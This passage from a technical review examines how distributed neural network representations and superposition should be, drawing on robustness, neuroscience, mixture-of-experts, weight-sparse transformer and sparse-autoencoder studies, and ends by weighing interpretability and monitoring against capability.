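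Language models show no reliable benefit from size either. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters by adding a few carefully chosen tokens to the end of a text. The models had been trained to classify texts but not to resist attacks. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in comparing the lengths of two words.

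Larger models did need fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, although training them took more computing power overall. This is compatible with the abundance regime, where spare capacity helps a network once it is trained to use that capacity for defence. But Howe and colleagues didn't measure superposition, and larger models could need fewer examples for many other reasons.

Larger models may also have no fewer features per dimension than smaller ones, in which case reduced superposition could not make them more robust. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that larger language models represent more features as well as having more dimensions, so superposition, and the vulnerability it causes, may persist as models grow. Their experiments show that superposition can cause vulnerability, but not that vulnerability requires superposition. Other weaknesses may therefore remain even if superposition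 falls, and an attacker will use whichever one needs the smallest change to the input.

To show that superposition is the main cause of a large network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs, researchers would have to change the amount of superposition while keeping the network's size, data and accuracy the same. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this in real models. A more practical first test would be to attack a model, then reset the many weakly activated features in one layer to their original values and leave the strongly changed ones alone. If the attack works by adding up small amounts of interference, this should restore the right answer much more often than resetting the same number of randomly chosen features.

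## How distributed a representation should be: arguments and training experiments

Giving every concept its own neuron would avoid the overlap between features that an attacker can exploit. But a network can easily lose a concept that depends on a single neuron, and when concepts share neurons, what the network learns about one can carry over to the others. Psychologists and neuroscientists debated this trade-off decades before anyone studied it in language models.

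### Why spread a concept over many units?

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart made the classic case for distributed representations in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). One of their arguments is efficiency. Ten units can represent ten items if each item has its own unit, but 120 if each item activates a different set of three units.

Another argument for distributed representations is that similar concepts can share what the network learns. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose ten units represent chimpanzees, and eight of them also help to represent gorillas. Raising the weight from each of the ten to a "likes onions" output by 0.1 raises that output by 1 for chimpanzees and by 0.8 for gorillas. With a dedicated unit for each species, the output for gorillas wouldn't change. But if only chimpanzees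 like onions, the overlap makes the output for gorillas less accurate. Generalisation and interference are therefore the same effect, and whether it helps depends on which concepts overlap.

The third argument is tolerance of damage. Suppose a tenth of a layer's neurons fail at random. A concept with one dedicated neuron has a 10% chance of being lost. If 20 neurons carry it equally, its signal typically weakens by about a tenth, and the chance of losing more than half of them is less than one in a million. But if those neurons also carry other concepts, their failure weakens those too, so spreading replaces the complete loss of a few concepts with a slight weakening of many.

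### The case for dedicated units

*Connectionist Modelling in Psychology* (Page, 2000) and *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (Bowers, 2009) defended dedicated units. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that represents one person or thing.

Dedicated units avoid a problem known as the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network represents each of four items by activating two of four units: A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 3 and 4, C activates 1 and 3, and D activates 2 and 4. A and B together activate all four units, and so do C and D, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the units' activity. Giving each item its own unit removes this ambiguity and lets a researcher see which items are present by looking at single units.

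A network with dedicated units can still have the benefits of distributed representations. In Page's models, the dedicated units receive input from a layer with distributed representations, so an unfamiliar input can partly activate the units for several similar items. A network can also have several dedicated units for the same item, which protects it against damage, but this redundancy uses up units that could have represented something else.

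Bowers argued that recordings from animal and human brains are compatible with dedicated units, because some neurons respond to very few of the stimuli shown. But as with the French neuron in Pythia, these neurons may also respond to others that the experimenters did not show.

### Mixing makes some tasks easier and others harder

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables. *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) argued that such neurons let a linear readout make more distinctions.

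For example, suppose one neuron is active when a light is on, another is active when a tone is playing, and an animal must act when exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of the two neurons with a threshold can do this. If each signal alone pushes the sum above a positive threshold, both together push it even higher. Adding a third neuron that is active only when both signals are present solves the problem:

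$$\text{light} + \text{tone} - 2 \times \text{both}$$

This sum is 1 when exactly one signal is present and 0 otherwise. The mixing has to be nonlinear because rotating the first two neurons' activity adds no new distinctions.

Rigotti and colleagues looked for this effect in prefrontal cortex neurons by estimating how many dimensions their activity covered across task conditions. According to Shi and colleagues, the activity reached the maximum number of dimensions, but only after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling. Simulated neurons with the same amount of noise, each responding to a single variable, didn't reach the maximum.

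Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, modelled neurons that respond to two stimuli with an average of their responses to each one alone. In their simulations, mixing reduced the accuracy of recovering each stimulus more than either halving the neurons' response strength or doubling their noise variance relative to their average response.

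This result doesn't apply directly to superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that both stimuli are present on every trial, the mixing weights can't be negative, and the readouts don't use a threshold to remove small errors. The toy networks differ in all three respects.

In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) considered what share of inputs a mixed neuron should respond to. A neuron that responds to very few inputs helps to separate similar ones, but a little noise may stop it from responding when it should. A neuron that responds to many inputs is more consistent but separates them less well. In the realistic cases they analysed, the best share was close to 10%. They also found that the best share depends on the task, so 10% isn't a target for language models, which have to distinguish far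 more situations than an animal in a laboratory task.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

The most direct way to test these arguments is to change how much sharing a network can do and see whether it performs better. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, then split each hidden neuron into several with different inputs. A neuron with 32 inputs might become two with 16 each. The new neurons also need output weights, so they removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, then continued training.

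In one task, the network had to decide whether at least one of eight clauses was true, where each clause was the AND of four on/off inputs. A network with eight neurons was 78.7% accurate. Splitting every neuron in two while keeping each clause's inputs together raised accuracy to 99.4%, compared with 88.7% for random splits.

Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer collisions, in which one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses and training pulls its weights in conflicting directions. If each new neuron receives a random half of the inputs, it has about a 1/2⁸ chance of receiving all eight inputs of two particular clauses. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of the original.

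A random split can also separate the inputs of a clause. Each original neuron's split keeps all four inputs of a given clause together only about 10% of the time, so with eight original neurons, about 43% of clauses would have no neuron that receives all of their inputs. Kong and colleagues' calculation includes a width condition that prevents this, but this network was too narrow to meet it. That may be why random splits did worse than informed ones here.

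On image tasks, random splits usually did as well as informed splits, which grouped inputs that were related according to the trained weights. The table shows accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The classifiers received features from CLIP, a separate image model that the researchers didn't train further.

| Neurons before splitting | Not split | Random split, separate inputs | Random split, overlapping inputs |
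|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

In the last column, the new neurons chose their inputs independently, so their choices could overlap. This version kept most of the gain in the narrowest networks but did worse than the unsplit network at widths of 32 neurons or more. Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving the new neurons separate inputs, which reduces collisions.

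Their own calculation doesn't support this conclusion. It assumes that each neuron's inputs are chosen independently, so it predicts just as large a drop in collisions for the overlapping version. Missing inputs are a simpler explanation. If two neurons each receive a random half of the original inputs, together they miss a quarter of them on average.

The large gain at four neurons can also be explained without interference. The unsplit layer has to represent 100 classes with four numbers, and splitting its neurons gives the output layer more numbers to use. Splitting also adds nonlinearity, since each new neuron has its own ReLU.

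Kong and colleagues also measured the total capacity of the features, as Scherlis and colleagues defined it for toy networks. In networks that started with eight neurons and learned eight clauses, it rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with informed splits and to 6.8 with random ones. But total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so adding neurons raises its upper limit. Capacity alone also doesn't explain the accuracy, because the two kinds of split had nearly the same capacity but differed in accuracy by 11 percentage points in the longer-trained example above.

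One result does fit the interference explanation. With 40 classes, the gain from random splits fell from 0.8 percentage points at 10 neurons to less than 0.2 at 25. When the number of classes grew with the number of neurons, the gain was still 0.9 points at 25 neurons and 100 classes. The benefit thus depends on how much the network has to represent relative to its width. If larger language models also represent proportionally more features, splitting might still help them, but Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers.

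### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few experts, or feed-forward blocks, to process each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition than dense models. A dense model computes every neuron for every token, so a neuron dedicated to a rare feature wastes computation on most tokens. A dedicated neuron takes much less computation if the model computes only the neurons it needs.

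In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this with toy networks that had to store and recover 100 features. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the others split 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. Features in different experts couldn't interfere directly because they shared no dimensions.

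The dense network recovered the features more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In a smaller example with six dimensions, the dense network stored ten features and the mixture stored eight, so part of the reduction in superposition came from storing fewer features. Both kinds of network had the same total number of parameters, but the mixtures used only some of them on each input.

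Chaudhari and colleagues' measure of superposition also needs checking. They weight each expert's number of features per dimension by how much the network uses that expert, then divide by the number of active experts. This is correct if the weights are probabilities of use, which add up to the number of active experts. But they also describe the weights as normalised shares of the output, which add up to 1. If so, the formula would understate superposition fivefold in the network with 20 experts, five of them active. It would still be correct for the network with four experts, which uses one at a time and also had less superposition than the dense network.

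*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used sparse probes on 12 language models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and elements of the typesetting language LaTeX. Single neurons inside experts detected concepts better than single neurons in dense models did. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts. For example, single neurons did better in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

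The extra parameters of mixture-of-experts models don't seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about the same total and uses all of them for each token.

Routing makes the comparison less even than it looks, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If an expert receives only French text and program code, a neuron can detect French perfectly by distinguishing it from code, even if it would also have fired on Spanish, because the router has already filtered out the Spanish. The expert may also receive only some of the French tokens, so its neuron needn't detect the rest.

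They also reported the best expert and layer for each concept. A model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers offers 1,024 chances to find a good neuron, while a dense model with 32 layers offers 32. A fairer test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and then score its neuron on all tokens, counting the neuron as inactive whenever the router doesn't select that expert. It would also search the same number of neurons in both models.

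Experts with cleaner neurons can still handle more than one topic. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had one coherent topic, its features should fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random features would fall into about 16.6, so the experts had some coherence but covered many unrelated topics.

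Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together and so cause little interference. Another reason they give is that developers usually penalise a router for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to keep their use even. The number of groups also depends on how finely the researchers divide the meanings, which they sorted into about 50.

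The two findings are compatible because routing can reduce the number of concepts a neuron has to distinguish at any one time, while the expert as a whole still handles many topics. Some of the sharing may have moved from neurons to experts.

### Transformers with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero, which limits the connections between neurons. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A concept spread over many neurons needs many connections, so this constraint pushes the model to use fewer neurons for each concept.

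They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

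The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records its type. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how Gao and colleagues measured size. Their main measure counts connections, but their search removes whole nodes, such as neurons. The count for a dense circuit therefore includes every weak connection between the nodes it keeps. If 100 neurons read from the same 100 dimensions, the dense circuit has 10,000 connections. If only one in 100 of those weights remained, it would have about 100 connections. Counting nodes, or removing unnecessary connections from the dense circuits too, would give a fairer comparison.

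Making a model of a given size sparser produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Wider models with the same number of layers had a better trade-off between circuit size and loss. Increasing a model's total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both its loss and the size of its circuits.

Less interference could explain this, but so could more freedom in where to put the nonzero weights. The position of each nonzero weight also carries information. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, and one among a billion takes about 30. A larger model can therefore express more functions with the same number of nonzero weights.

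The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Training them on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, says that keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

For harder tasks, even the sparse models often spread a concept over several neurons that also had other functions, though less than dense models did. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition among a few neurons may be useful. Their models may also have been too narrow to give each concept its own neuron, since they had thousands of dimensions, while large SAEs have millions of units.

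A later project studied single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of a dense 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

### Activation functions that limit sharing

Another approach limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer kept only the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. Their main model had 8,192 neurons per layer, at most eight of which were active on each token.

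To score interpretability, another language model read the text that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used only that description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
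| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model 32-fold raised the score by 0.10, while limiting the widest model to eight active neurons raised it by another 0.20. Extra width alone therefore made neurons only slightly more interpretable. The ordinary training loss doesn't reward a network for separating concepts into different neurons, as long as later layers can read the concepts.

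Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss of their 35 models approximately followed

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where M is the number of neurons divided by the token width. By this formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight takes about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss unchanged. They conclude that moderate widening can offset strong sparsity. But the cost is higher when the starting point is an ordinary dense model. The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024, which is eight times as many. It also has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, so it saves arithmetic only in the step after that.

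They then reversed the process by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's signal was mostly concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined signals about body parts, words after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The dense layer reproduced the original output with about 8% error. This shows that compressing features from real text can produce polysemantic neurons, although the dense layer learned only to copy, not to predict text.

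The concepts that shared dense neurons were often related. Sparse neurons that frequently fired together had more similar patterns in the dense layer than those that rarely did. If the layer had only minimised interference, it might have kept these concepts apart. The result is closer to what Prieto and colleagues found for words such as "December" and "Christmas", whose overlapping representations often help the decoder.

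The softmax linear unit (SoLU) encourages sparse activity without a fixed limit on how many neurons can be active. It multiplies each activation by its softmax value, which is much higher for large activations than for small ones. For example, activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 in four neurons become about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0, while four activations of 1 become 0.25 each. SoLU therefore preserves concentrated activity better than activity spread over several neurons.

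Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced this function in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). It increased the share of neurons that people could easily interpret, while barely reducing the model's performance. But Korznikov and colleagues note that the function can hide features that share neurons instead of removing them. Small activations can still carry information, and a later normalisation step can enlarge them again.

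The loss in performance also depends on the architecture. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU to small image classifiers. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in designs based on MobileNet, a family of networks for phones and other small devices, but only by about 1% in ConvNeXt, a newer design. Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs rely on interference.

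Two of their other results make this conclusion doubtful. Replacing the normalisation method in a MobileNet design reduced the drop to 17%, so much of the damage came from how SoLU interacted with normalisation. SoLU also made the features in one MobileNet design more similar in direction, whereas a method for reducing interference should make them less similar. The experiment shows that SoLU can damage a network, but not that a loss of superposition caused the damage.

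### How many units a concept uses depends on what counts as one concept

A concept can have one dedicated unit or many depending on how finely a researcher defines it. Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split general features into specific ones, so the same concept looks more distributed in a larger SAE even though the underlying network hasn't changed.

An SAE with the right number of units can still fail to find a layer's true directions. The sparse layers of Korznikov and colleagues allow a rare test of this, because each layer's output is a sum of known directions, one for each active neuron. They gave an SAE as many units as the layer had neurons and let it activate as many at a time as the layer did. The SAE reproduced the layer's output with an error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest SAE direction was 0.465. Perfect recovery would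 give 1, and the best of 8,192 random directions would give about 0.24.

A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, did better, with a similarity of 0.709 and an error of 1%. An SAE uses only the output, so it can find a different set of directions that adds up to almost the same result. Counting SAE units therefore can't establish how widely a model spreads a concept, even when the SAE reconstructs the activations well.

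Some concepts also don't fit a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues on language models that arrange days, months and years in circles. Changing the activations within the plane of each circle changed the models' answers to simple calendar questions, so the models used this arrangement.

Representing the days of the week on a circle in two shared dimensions saves space and can also make such calculations easier. If the days are equally spaced, the network can add two days by rotating the activation vector two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. If each day had its own unit, the network would need connections that map each day to the right answer.

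The choice of what to call a feature also changes the number of features. If each day of the week is a feature, the circle holds seven features in two dimensions, which looks like superposition. If "day of the week" is one two-dimensional feature, it fits in those dimensions without superposition. Shi and colleagues mention another model that represents a count along a curve. An SAE splits this curve into separate units that cover different parts of it. The number of units then depends on how accurately the SAE approximates the curve, and there is no natural number of separate concepts to recover.

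### Different features, layers and aims

The best amount of sharing probably differs between features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. These criteria conflict when a safety-critical feature is also rare.

Suppose a monitor looks for signs of a dangerous behaviour that occurs on one token in 100,000. With the 0.6% false detection rate from the earlier example of a width-512 layer, it would raise about 600 false alarms for every real case. Ordinary training would do little to lower that rate, because such a rare feature barely affects the average loss. Developers who need to monitor the feature might therefore have to train for a cleaner representation of it, even if superposition works well for most other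 rare features.

The best degree of distribution may also differ between layers. In the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the phrases that share neurons in the early layers rarely occur at the same token. A property such as "this text is in French", which individual neurons detect in the middle layers, stays active across many tokens alongside many other properties, so interference with it would do more harm.

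The best degree of sharing also depends on which resource is limited. For a fixed number of neurons, sharing seems to improve capability, since the dense toy network had a lower loss than the mixtures, and the sparse transformer needed eight times as many neurons to match a dense one. If extra neurons are easy to add and the main constraint is the number of *active* neurons, a larger number of dedicated neurons could be the better choice. Kong and colleagues instead fixed the number of nonzero weights and found that using more neurons with fewer connections each improved accuracy.

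How robust a distributed representation is depends on the threat. Spreading a concept over many neurons protects it from random damage to the network, but overlap with other concepts can help an attacker who controls the input. Dedicated neurons are easier to read but not necessarily robust. In one of the weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly, and it did. The readable circuit made this weakness easier to find, and the same attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.
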